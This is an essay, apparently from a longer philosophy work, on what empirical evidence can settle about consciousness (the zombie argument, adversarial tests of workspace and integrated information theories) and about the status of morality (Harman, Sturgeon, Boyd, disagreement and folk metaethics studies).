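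Gettier's paper fits this description quite well. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. Gettier explained why this isn't knowledge. Smith's belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, but he doesn't know how many he has, and he based the belief on the coins in Jones's pocket. Deutsch adds that Kripke didn't rely on the Gödel story alone. Kripke noted, for example, that many people know of Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers. Dedekind discovered those axioms first, yet these people are not talking about Dedekind when they say "Peano".

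But reasons need support too. One might explain Gettier's verdict by the principle that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are only 52, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts. Most philosophers who accept this verdict reject the principle or amend it. They are using a judgement about a case as evidence, even if they can also argue about that judgement. Cappelen and Deutsch are right that philosophers do more than report reactions, so experiments on quick verdicts may underestimate philosophers' methods. But Cappelen and Deutsch don't show that philosophers can make their arguments without relying on such verdicts.

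The same is true of zombies. Chalmers argues at length that they are possible, but one of his premises is that the idea contains no hidden contradiction, and some physicalists think it does. Anyone can settle Law's party puzzle by naming the four guests, but the two sides have no agreed way to settle the question about zombies.

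## What experiments can settle about consciousness

The modern identity theory began as a scientific proposal. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place suggested that sensations might turn out to be brain processes, as lightning had turned out to be an electrical discharge. Critics objected that "sensation" and "brain process" don't mean the same thing. Place pointed out that "lightning" and "electrical discharge" don't either, and that people saw lightning long before they knew anything about electricity. Another objection was that a person can see a green after-image although nothing in her brain is green. Place replied that she is reporting the kind of experience she normally has when she looks at something green, and that having this experience could be a brain process without anything being green.

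J. J. C. Smart defended the theory that sensations are brain processes in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), but he admitted that experiments could support only part of it. Scientists can test whether sensations are processes in the brain, the heart or the liver, and the evidence overwhelmingly favours the brain. But Smart could conceive of no experiment that would decide whether sensations are brain processes or, as epiphenomenalists think, non-physical accompaniments of them. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory that the Earth came into existence in 4004 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No fossil could refute that theory. Smart thought we should reject both theories because they are needlessly complicated. Epiphenomenalists, for example, need many extra laws, each linking a complex brain process to a feeling, and these laws explain nothing else.

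### Octopuses and ferrets

Putnam argued in 1967, on empirical grounds, that the identity theory was probably false. If pain is one kind of physical state, then humans, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state whenever they are in pain, although their brains differ greatly. The theory also has to hold for other mental states, so it would fail if, say, hunger had one physical basis in octopuses and another in mammals. Putnam thought such cases were overwhelmingly likely. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it persuaded many of them to become functionalists.

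Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), reply that a physical difference counts as multiple realisation only if the two things do the same job in different ways. For example, a corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings count, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one that work the same way do not. By this standard, Polger and Shapiro find much less multiple realisation in neuroscience than Putnam expected. One apparent case is a well-known experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. However, the hearing area had developed some of the organisation typical of visual areas, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it, so the experiment may only have produced an inferior version of the usual mechanism in an unusual place.

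Neuroscientists can find out how octopus brains and human brains differ, but someone still has to decide how alike two states must be to count as the same mental state. An identity theorist could say that octopus pain and human pain are two kinds of state with one name, just as "jade" is the name of two different minerals. Physicalism is compatible with their being one kind of state or two, so this evidence only helps people choose between versions of physicalism.

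### The zombie argument

The best-known argument against physicalism needs no evidence from neuroscience. It grew out of Chalmers's distinction in the 1990s between the easy problems of consciousness and the hard one. Dupré's *Hard and Easy Questions about Consciousness* lists some of the easy problems, such as how people tell things apart, report their own mental states and control their behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. These may take a century to solve, but the ordinary methods of cognitive science suit them. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. A complete account of how the brain detects an injury and produces a wince would still seem not to explain why the injury hurts.

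Let P be all the physical truths about the world, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain. The argument is then:

1. P & not-Q is conceivable. A world physically identical to ours but without experience, a zombie world, involves no contradiction that even ideal reasoning would reveal.
2. If P & not-Q is conceivable in this sense, it is possible.
3. If P & not-Q is possible, the physical truths don't determine all the truths, so physicalism is false.
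4. So physicalism is false.

The argument gives neuroscientists nothing to test. The first premise is conceptual, since it depends on whether our concepts of the physical and of experience rule the case out. The second is a general claim about how conceivability relates to possibility, and anyone who knows it presumably knows it a priori. The third follows from what "physicalism" means. The argument also assumes that Q is true, but each of us can supply an example from our own experience, such as feeling pain.

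Dupré denies that the first premise makes sense. People explain what zombies lack by saying that there is nothing it is like to be one. He replies that we can say what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, by describing her life or how she feels about it, but that there is no further, indescribable "what it is like" of the kind philosophers have in mind. He is right that the phrase is odd. But if a dentist forgets the anaesthetic, the pain matters to the patient, and she can complain about it without using the phrase. Dupré's argument therefore works better against this way of talking about experience than against the hard problem itself.

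Most physicalists today deny the second premise. They say zombies are conceivable but impossible, like water without H2O. If pain is a certain brain process, nothing could have that process without the pain, however easily we can imagine it.

Chalmers has a good reply about water. Someone who imagines water without H2O is imagining a possible world where a different liquid fills the rivers and taps, and her only mistake is to call that liquid "water". We can't redescribe the zombie world in this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So if zombies are impossible, we can coherently conceive of an impossible world without misdescribing a possible one. Chalmers says that such an impossibility would result from a "strong necessity", and he doubts that there are any. *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem* (Chalmers 2013) defends this argument against Papineau and others.

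Physicalists can answer that pain is a special case because of how we think about it. We may think of a brain process through a scientific description and of pain by having or remembering it, which would explain why we can't get from one to the other by reasoning alone. If the pain is the brain process, we don't need a law or principle to connect them. This shows how the second premise could be false, but not that it is. The two sides disagree about what makes things possible, which brain scans can't settle.

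### A test designed by opponents

Neuroscientists have tried to identify the brain processes that accompany consciousness. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes how the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a crate of wine in 1998 that neuroscientists would find them within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, at the conference where researchers presented the first results of a large test of two leading theories. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design an experiment together and say beforehand which results would count against each side's theory.

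According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of brain areas broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the power of a network to influence itself as a whole, and a quantity called phi measures this power. Nobody can yet calculate phi for a human brain, but the theory's defenders expect it to be highest towards the back.

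*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which appeared in three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so only some of the pictures were relevant to their task. The researchers scanned blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in the skulls of the other 34, who were patients with epilepsy. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

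| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must represent it | The back of the brain represents it best, and the front adds nothing | Both areas represented category, but only the back clearly represented orientation |
| When? | Bursts of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A burst at the start but not at the end, and some lasting activity at the back |
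| Which areas work in step? | Briefly, the front and the areas that recognise faces or objects | Throughout, early visual areas and the areas that recognise faces or objects | The planned measure supported neither theory |

To find out where the brain represents a picture, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time with data from electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70 per cent of the time with data from prefrontal electrodes. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the prefrontal cortex carried information about the category. But the electrodes there gave no sign of whether a face was turned left, turned right or facing forward. With magnetic measurements, the program got the direction right 35 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 33 per cent expected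 from guessing.

The timing results were worse for workspace theory. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, none recorded the predicted bursts at both the start and the end of a picture. The same analysis detected that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could pick it up. Integrated information theory passed this test, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. The theory then failed the test of connections, because activity in the relevant areas synchronized only briefly and at lower frequencies than predicted. Using a different measure that they added later, the researchers found brief links between the visual areas and the front of the brain that fit workspace theory better.

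Defenders of integrated information theory accepted that their prediction about connections had failed. They suggested that they might have chosen the wrong frequencies, and noted that the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Defenders of workspace theory accepted that the missing burst at the end was a challenge, but suggested that people had stopped paying attention to each picture before it disappeared. That may be true, but the design assumed that people consciously saw each picture for as long as it was there, and nobody asked them when they had stopped noticing it.

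They also made the better point that neurons at the back of the brain respond to pictures even under general anaesthesia. If an unconscious brain would show much the same lasting activity, finding it is weak evidence that the activity is what makes people conscious. The experiment never compared pictures that people saw consciously with pictures that they didn't, so it couldn't show whether the lasting activity occurs only with conscious sight.

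Quine described this situation. Neither theory predicts what electrodes will record without further assumptions about where in the brain its main process occurs, and a defender can give up those assumptions and keep the rest of the theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this. Zimmer (2025), reporting for the New York Times, quotes critics who think this makes the test nearly worthless. Joel Snyder, a psychologist, said that other theories could have yielded the same predictions. Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, doubted that the results had affected either theory. In 2023, 124 experts had signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because it may imply that plants are slightly conscious.

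Lau's complaint is too strong. Before the test, it was reasonable to expect a burst of prefrontal activity whenever a picture vanished, and now we should expect it much less. Theories in other sciences also survive failed predictions for a while. But if defenders of these theories keep replacing the assumptions that fail, it will become hard to say what the theories predict.

### Follow-up experiments

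Workspace theorists have already changed one prediction. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a new test on macaques and mice, which again involves defenders of both theories. In the 2025 test, a burst at the end of each picture was a central prediction of workspace theory. In the new test, the theory predicts this burst only if the animal notices the picture disappear, and its defenders give the prediction little weight. The new version of the theory also holds that the brain actively maintains a picture for as long as the animal is conscious of it, rather than storing it silently between bursts, as the 2025 version held. These changes may be improvements, but they mean that the failure in 2025 counts against an older version of the theory.

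The new experiment has a great advantage because the researchers can interfere with the brain as well as record from it. They will use electrical stimulation to disturb the prefrontal cortex in macaques and light to silence it in mice, and then see whether areas further back still represent the picture or sound. They plan to collect data until the results support one hypothesis about the brain at least ten times as strongly as its rival. This ratio, the Bayes factor, is a likelihood ratio that averages over the different sizes an effect might have.

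Even so, both theories could pass this part of the test. Workspace theory passes if disturbing the prefrontal cortex changes how well areas further back represent the stimulus in macaques, and makes them represent it worse in mice. Integrated information theory passes if areas further back still represent the stimulus better than chance. Suppose a program can identify the picture from activity in these areas 90 per cent of the time normally and 70 per cent of the time with the prefrontal cortex silenced, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Both predictions would then be correct, and the experiment would not favour either theory.

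*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, also published in 2026 but from another collaboration, concerns a more distinctive prediction. The blind spot is the small region of each eye's view where the eye has no receptors. According to integrated information theory, how space looks depends on how neurons are connected, even when they are inactive. So unusual connections in the part of the brain that deals with the blind spot should distort how space looks there. Rival theories don't obviously predict this from connections alone. Results here could therefore be more informative about integrated information theory than another map of where the brain responds to faces.

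The first consortium has also released data for others to use and run a second large experiment, which Radboud University said it was analysing. But more data will not remove every difficulty. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the 2025 results reveal more about the measurements than about the theories, because several theories share the predictions that those measurements can test. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, doubts that either theory testing or epistemic iteration can overcome the field's difficulties. In epistemic iteration, researchers use a rough measure to build a theory and then use the theory to improve the measure, as physicists did with thermometers. Consciousness researchers face an extra difficulty because they usually depend on people's reports, and macaques and mice can't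 give any.

All these experiments compare theories about which physical processes go with consciousness. The answer could help doctors tell whether an unresponsive patient is in pain. But even if every researcher agreed that pain occurs exactly when a certain kind of activity takes place at the back of the brain, physicalists and epiphenomenalists could still disagree about whether the pain is that activity. Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, co-wrote the 2025 paper and could have accepted any of its possible results.

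### Veit and Chappell on what the science supports

In January 2026, Walter Veit and another philosopher argued in public about whether this research nevertheless supports physicalism. *Is consciousness everywhere?* (Veit, 2026) attacks panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world and present in all matter. Veit finds the idea beautiful but thinks that is no reason to believe it, and he says panpsychists want to revolutionise or abandon physics to make room for consciousness.

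In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), the panpsychist Philip Goff credits Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington with fitting consciousness into the scientific picture in the 1920s. Their idea was roughly that physicists describe what matter does but leave open what it is in itself, so consciousness could be part of what matter is in itself. This view doesn't change the equations of physics. Goff concludes that findings in neuroscience are neutral between physicalism, dualism and panpsychism, whose supporters interpret them differently.

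Richard Yetter Chappell made the same point in reply to Veit, who had called the scientific study of consciousness physicalist. Chappell called this "stolen valor" because physicalists were taking credit for scientists' achievements. He pointed out that the science would be exactly the same if epiphenomenalism were true, because it and physicalism are "empirically indistinguishable". Veit quotes these remarks in *What's the Point of Philosophy?* (Psychology Today, 2026) and answers that he and Chappell disagree about what philosophy is. Chappell separates it sharply from science, while Veit complains that philosophers too often defend their theories without asking what makes one theory better than another.

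Chappell is right that findings about the brain can count against interactionism but don't support physicalism over epiphenomenalism.

Physicalism could still be part of a scientific view of the world even if no experiment can distinguish it from its rivals. Ordinary geology is also empirically indistinguishable from the theory that the Earth began in 4004 BC with its fossils in place. Yet nobody objects when geologists claim scientific support for saying that the Earth is billions of years old. They prefer the simpler theory, and most people regard that preference as part of science. If Veit can defend physicalism in the same way, then Chappell's point about experiments is true but doesn't show that the science is neutral.

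Chappell could answer that the cases differ. Nobody has a geological argument that fossils appeared suddenly, ready-made, whereas dualists think the zombie argument shows that experience is non-physical. If that argument is sound, a theory without non-physical experience is simple because it leaves out something real. If it fails, epiphenomenalists have added something for no good reason. So we can't appeal to simplicity here until we have decided how strong the zombie argument is, and the science doesn't settle that.

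Veit also holds that consciousness is an adaptation, and defends this against a critic in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*. If he is right, consciousness does something useful for animals and epiphenomenalism is false. But the evidence biologists can collect is about nerves and behaviour. They might show that animals with a certain way of weighing dangers and rewards leave more offspring. An epiphenomenalist will say that natural selection favoured the brain process and that the feeling came with it. Veit needs the further premise that the feeling is the process, or at least causes some of its effects, which epiphenomenalists deny.

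### Why people say that consciousness is puzzling

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers asked why people say that there is a hard problem, a question that experiments could help answer. Saying so is behaviour, and scientists can try to explain it like any other. They can find out how many people think that a zombie is possible, at what age children begin to find experience mysterious, and whether these reactions vary across cultures. They can also look for the brain processes behind them.

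One kind of explanation starts from how little the brain registers about its own workings. When we see a red tomato, we notice the redness but not the processing that lets us see it. The redness may therefore seem simple and unlike anything physical. If this is right, people should find an experience more mysterious when they can notice less about what produces it, and psychologists could test that.

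Dupré has a historical explanation of why philosophers find consciousness puzzling. From the seventeenth century onwards, they often held that we see a tomato by being aware of a red item in the mind. They later gave up that theory of perception, but Dupré thinks they kept the inner items, which no longer helped to explain anything. He also quotes the psychologist Merlin Donald, who dismissed the hard problem as a "local squabble" and thought we should instead explain how humans became able to have such squabbles. If Dupré's history is the main explanation, people with no exposure to this tradition should rarely be puzzled about consciousness in the way Chalmers is. If they are just as puzzled, the cause is probably more basic than a philosophical tradition.

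In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau agrees with Chalmers that we need to explain these reactions. He is glad that Chalmers doesn't attribute them simply to the conceptual gap between the physical facts and the facts about experience, since many other pairs of concepts have a gap too. Nobody can work out by thinking alone that Cicero was Tully, but people who learn that they were the same man stop feeling that there must have been two, whereas people who accept that pain is a brain process often still feel that it must be something more. Papineau thinks that physicalists can explain this feeling while still holding that the identity is a posteriori.

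Suppose that scientists found a complete physical explanation of why people believe in the hard problem. Chalmers considered an argument that this would debunk beliefs about consciousness. Applied to the belief that experience is non-physical, it goes as follows:

1. There is a complete explanation of why people believe that experience is non-physical, and it doesn't mention anything non-physical.
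2. If so, people would have the belief whether or not it was true.
3. If people would have a belief whether or not it was true, they aren't justified in holding it, unless they have some other reason for it.
4. So, without another reason, people aren't justified in believing that experience is non-physical.

This argument has some force, but it can't show that the belief is false. If a woman finds that her clock stopped at three yesterday, she loses her reason to think it is three o'clock now, but it may still be three o'clock. Similarly, suppose someone gives dualism a probability of 30 per cent before considering how mysterious experience seems. She then decides that experience is three times as likely to seem mysterious if dualism is true, which raises the probability to about 56 per cent. If she learns that experience would seem just as mysterious either way, she should go back to 30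 per cent, not to zero.

The argument also threatens some beliefs more than others. A physicalist can explain a man's belief that he is in pain by saying that he is, since on her view pain is one of the belief's physical causes. So a physical explanation of the belief needn't debunk it. Illusionists can't say this, because they deny that consciousness exists. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* objects that physicalist illusionism leaves no rational basis for our judgements about consciousness and also threatens our knowledge of physics. Physicists learn about the world partly by looking at their instruments, so a theory on which they are wrong about seeing could cast doubt on what they learn. But illusionists can reply that physicists need only be right about what the instruments show, which doesn't require a correct theory of what seeing is.

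Dualists could say that their belief rests on the zombie argument, not on a feeling of mystery. A brain scientist might explain every step in a mathematician's thinking without casting doubt on her proof, since other people can check it. But people who check the zombie argument disagree about its first two premises, and many who accept the first do so because zombies seem conceivable to them. An explanation of why zombies would seem conceivable even if they weren't would weaken that reason. It would do less to weaken a defence of the premise that showed in detail why the idea of a zombie involves no contradiction.

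Interactionists have more at stake in the research. If non-physical experience causes people to say that they are conscious, a purely physical explanation of what they say must have a gap. Finding that gap would be strong evidence for interactionism, and finding a complete explanation would count against it. Epiphenomenalists expect the physical explanation to be complete. They can say that a person knows about her pain by having it, not through anything it causes, even though her zombie twin, who feels no pain, would falsely say the same thing.

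## What evidence can settle about the status of morality

A moral realist who thinks wrongness causes nothing has more to explain than an epiphenomenalist, because the epiphenomenalist can say she knows about her pain by having it, and nobody knows about wrongness that way. Philosophers have looked for evidence about the status of morality in what explains our moral judgements, how far people disagree, whether moral judgements motivate, what ordinary people believe about morality, and how humans came to have moral beliefs. Others think no such evidence could bear on whether there are moral truths.

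### Protons and a burning cat

Harman begins *Ethics and observation*, from a 1977 book, by conceding that people can test moral principles against cases. The principle that it is always better to save five people than one seems right when a doctor can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others, but wrong when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. Harman also accepts that people can see that something is wrong without working it out, as when they turn a corner and find hoodlums setting fire to a cat. A physicist relies on training in much the same way when he sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton."

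Harman thought the two cases differ in what explains the observer's thought. To explain why the physicist thought of a proton, it is reasonable to suppose that there was one and that it caused the trail. To explain why a passer-by thought "That's wrong", we need the cat, the petrol and her moral upbringing, but the actual wrongness of the act seems to add nothing. A course handout from Harvard University (2022) states the principle behind the comparison: one thing is evidence for another only if the second is part of the best explanation of the first. Harman considers this argument:

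1. We have evidence for claims of a certain kind only if such claims help to explain something we observe.
2. Moral claims never help to explain anything we observe.
3. So we have no evidence for any moral claim.

The second premise is the empirical one. Harman thought the first was too strong. For example, nobody observes the average American, but we have evidence about him because facts about him are just facts about Americans in general. We could have evidence about moral facts in the same way if they were just facts about, say, what serves people's interests. But nobody has a precise account of which interests count when they conflict, as they do in Room 306. Harman concluded that we should take seriously the possibility that there are no moral facts, but he left open whether that was true.

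Sturgeon disputed the second premise. His test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout (2009), is that if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have obtained had the assumption been false. By this test, Hitler's depravity is relevant to explaining why he ordered the extermination of the Jews, since he would not have done so without it. Peped's *Summary* gives another of Sturgeon's examples, that the anti-slavery movement in the United States would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. The wrongness of what the hoodlums did to the cat is also relevant to explaining why we think it wrong. As Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) explains, if the act had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel, and then we would not have thought it wrong.

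Harman would instead keep the burning cat and remove only the wrongness, which would leave the passer-by's thought unchanged. Sturgeon replied that physics does no better on that test, because if we keep the vapour trail and the physicist's training but remove the proton, he will still think he has seen one. That is a fair point, but physicists can check for protons in other ways, such as using a magnet to see how the path bends, whereas we have no second instrument for detecting wrongness.

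Sturgeon's test is also too easy to pass. An epiphenomenalist agrees that a patient wouldn't have winced if she hadn't been in pain, because the brain process that causes both would have been missing. Yet he denies that the pain explains the wince. Majors (2007) surveys the limits of the test in *Moral explanation* and thinks, on other grounds, that moral properties are indispensable to explanation.

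Even a good moral explanation might not favour realism. A flask may crack because the water in it is boiling, although particular molecules do the cracking. Boiling explains the crack by making it nearly certain that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called this a programme explanation. Sinclair argues that explanations such as "Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was morally depraved" fit this model and that expressivists can accept them. If so, such explanations can't help us decide between expressivism and its rivals.

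### Goodness as a natural kind

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd tried to show that goodness could be as respectable a subject for science as a biological species. Members of a species share most of a cluster of features, without needing to share any one defining feature, and causes such as interbreeding keep the cluster together. Boyd thought that friendship, health, control over one's own life and other things that meet important human needs form a similar cluster. They support one another, and habits such as mutual respect help hold them together.

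This part of Boyd's view can be tested. In 2010, for example, Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined the results of 148 studies and found that people with stronger social relationships had about 50 per cent better odds of surviving the period studied. If researchers found that human goods mostly undermined one another, Boyd would have to give up his claim that they form a cluster.

He needed a theory of reference to get from the cluster to moral realism. On his theory, a word refers to whatever property regulates its use over time, as H2O regulates the use of "water". If people tend to call things good because those things belong to the cluster, and correct their opinions as they learn more about it, then "good" refers to the cluster.

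Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's theory by imagining a Moral Twin Earth. Its people are much like us and use "right" and "wrong" to guide their conduct, but they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily. As a result, a property involving the consequences of acts regulates our use of "right", while a property involving duties regulates theirs. Suppose we call it right to sacrifice one person for five and they call it wrong. Boyd's theory implies that both communities may be correct, each about a different property. Yet we seem to disagree with them, as Eklund thought we would with people who approved of pushing the man off the bridge.

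Elliott and Isserow argue that analytic naturalists have no special difficulty with disagreement between communities. Experiments by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe also weaken the objection. Participants often judged that people from very different cultures disagreed about whether an act was wrong, without thinking that at least one had to be incorrect. So the feeling that we disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth is only weak evidence that their word and ours refer to the same property.

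That helps Boyd less than it may seem to. Realists usually want one moral truth for everyone. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, argues that we have excellent reason to doubt that people in the most fundamental moral disputes refer to the same properties when they say "good" and "right". If Horn is right, people may call many different properties goodness, with nothing to make one of them the real one.

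### Would fully informed people agree?

Mackie argued in 1977 that moral disagreement counts against objective values. Scientists disagree too, but usually because they are drawing uncertain conclusions from limited evidence. He thought it implausible that people who disagree about marriage have all examined the same moral facts and some have seen them badly. It seemed more likely to him that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than the reverse.

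Realists have an alternative explanation. People may share a moral principle and differ about the facts. In a standard example, the members of one community kill their parents before old age because they believe that people keep for ever the bodies they die with. They may care about their parents as much as we do. So the important question is what would happen if everyone knew the facts:

1. If there were objective moral truths that people could discover, people who were fully informed, impartial and clear-headed would mostly agree about them.
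2. Such people would still disagree widely.
3. So there are no objective moral truths that people could discover.

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for evidence on the second premise. They drew on the philosopher Richard Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children caught birds and tied them up as toys, and the birds often died. Adults seldom minded. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but couldn't find one.

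Doris and Plakias also used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour among white men in the American South. In one experiment, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent on average in the southerners and 33 per cent in the northerners. In another, employers received letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to come outside. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. Doris and Plakias doubted that mistakes about facts could explain these differences, and tentatively concluded that some moral disagreements would persist even in ideal conditions.

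The evidence is weaker than that. Cortisol measures stress, not moral opinion, and an employer can sympathise with a killer without thinking that he did right. The two regions may also differ in their beliefs about facts, such as what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. Nisbett and Cohen themselves traced the southern code to herding communities where the law was weak and a reputation for toughness protected a man's animals. Brandt's case is better because he looked for a difference in factual belief. But he couldn't find out what the Hopi adults would have thought after long reflection, or whether Americans who disapproved would have kept their view.

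Nobody has ever been fully informed, so any conclusion about ideal conditions is an extrapolation. Researchers could improve that extrapolation by studying whether particular moral disagreements shrink as people learn more. The first premise would still need an argument, since some realists think even ideal reasoners might miss some moral truths. Horn thinks the popular arguments from disagreement fail, but that disagreement of the right kind would prevent anyone from having justified beliefs about objective moral facts.

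### Judging without caring

It would be odd for someone to say sincerely that it is wrong to eat meat and feel no reluctance at all to eat it. Expressivists have used this connection to argue that moral judgements aren't simply beliefs:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it.
2. No belief can motivate a person by itself, without a desire.
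3. So moral judgements are not simply beliefs.

Philosophers call the first premise motivational internalism. In 2003 Adina Roskies, a philosopher also trained in neuroscience, argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, are counterexamples to it. The best-known of them, EVR, did well on tests of moral reasoning after an operation for a brain tumour, but lost his job, savings and marriage through a series of terrible decisions. Patients like him also lack the slight sweating that disturbing pictures cause in most people, though they respond normally to a loud noise. Roskies concluded that they make ordinary moral judgements but have no motivation to act on them.

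But sweat is a poor measure of motivation. Most people can feel that they ought to return a library book, and return it, without sweating more than usual. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine pointed out that the tests asked patients about imagined cases rather than what they themselves ought to do at that moment. EVR might have judged other people's dilemmas well but made no moral judgement when he faced his own. The patients' moral judgements may also be abnormal. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six people with this kind of damage were unusually willing to approve of acts such as smothering a baby to save a group in hiding.

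An internalist could also say that these patients only repeat what other people call wrong. This may be true, but he needs evidence for it besides their lack of motivation. If he counts a judgement as insincere just because it doesn't motivate, nothing could count against his premise. Researchers therefore need an account of what a moral judgement is before they can tell whether a patient has made one. Cullity argues more generally in *As You Were* that moral philosophy has implications for the study of moral judgement, as well as the other way round.

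Some internalists defend a weaker premise, that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational. EVR's terrible decisions suggest that he wasn't practically rational, so his case doesn't refute this premise. Even if Roskies is right about him, realists gain a reply to one argument for expressivism but no argument against error theory, since error theorists also think that moral judgements are beliefs.

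### What ordinary people think

Many realists claim that ordinary people experience morality as objective. They use something like Huemer's principle about how things seem to conclude that anti-realists have the burden of proof. The claim about ordinary people is empirical, and psychologists have tested it.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton students how far they agreed with 26 statements, on a scale from 1 to 6, and whether each statement was true, false or an opinion. The answers to some of the moral statements were:

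| Statement | Average agreement | Called it true |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fire on a crowd is bad | 5.79 | 68% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% |

The students then heard that someone else disagreed with them, and said whether that person must be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3 for how objective a student took a statement to be. Factual statements averaged 2.91, moral ones 2.56, social conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. Students' answers varied greatly from one moral issue to another, which weakens the apparent support for realism in the moral average. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, reanalysed this and three other early studies and found that they support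 a mixture of realism and anti-realism.

A student who thinks that each culture makes its own moral truths will also say that when two people from the same culture disagree about a moral issue, one must be wrong, so this answer doesn't show that the student is a realist. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, therefore offered cultural relativism, error theory and other anti-realist views as separate options. They explained the difference between moral and metaethical claims and checked that participants understood it. They excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for carelessness or poor comprehension, which left 117, all from an American college or an online platform. On questions about morality in general, 77 per cent of answers were anti-realist, compared with 89 per cent on particular issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Half of the participants gave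 anti-realist answers almost every time, and none consistently gave realist ones.

These percentages depend partly on the choice of options. In one task, four of the six options were anti-realist, so random guessing would have produced anti-realist answers 67 per cent of the time, and participants gave them 68 per cent of the time. They clearly weren't all guessing, because 30 per cent chose non-cognitivism and only 4 per cent chose error theory. In another study by Pölzler and Wright, people answering the same kind of question about disagreement mostly gave realist answers about science, so the question can detect realist views. The percentages also depend on how researchers code the answers. When Pölzler and Wright counted the answers about particular issues as earlier researchers had, the realist share rose from 11 per cent to 40.

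Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, doubt that most participants in this kind of research understand the questions. Goodwin and Darley had asked students to explain why the other person disagreed, and excluded 7 of 102 answers because the student had imagined a different situation or misunderstood in some other way. Bush and Moss recoded the explanations and found that only about 41 per cent clearly referred to a difference in moral attitudes. One student supposed that a person who approved of robbing a bank must be thinking of extreme circumstances.

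They also asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Bush judged that three answers clearly meant that moral truth doesn't depend on what people think, and Moss judged that none did. Twenty-three people gave nearly the opposite meaning, such as that everyone has different views. In a study by James Beebe, 45 per cent of American participants said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. They presumably meant that either might be right, since nobody knows. People may say the same about a disagreement over abortion for the same reason.

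Pölzler and Wright's training and checks partly meet this criticism, but they make it less clear whose opinions the study measured, because a lesson in metaethics may change what people think. Bush (2023), in *Schrödinger's Categories*, suggests that ordinary people may not even have a definite view about the question. Some may answer it to seem tolerant. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, report evidence that people treat answers about objectivity as signs of whether someone tolerates disagreement.

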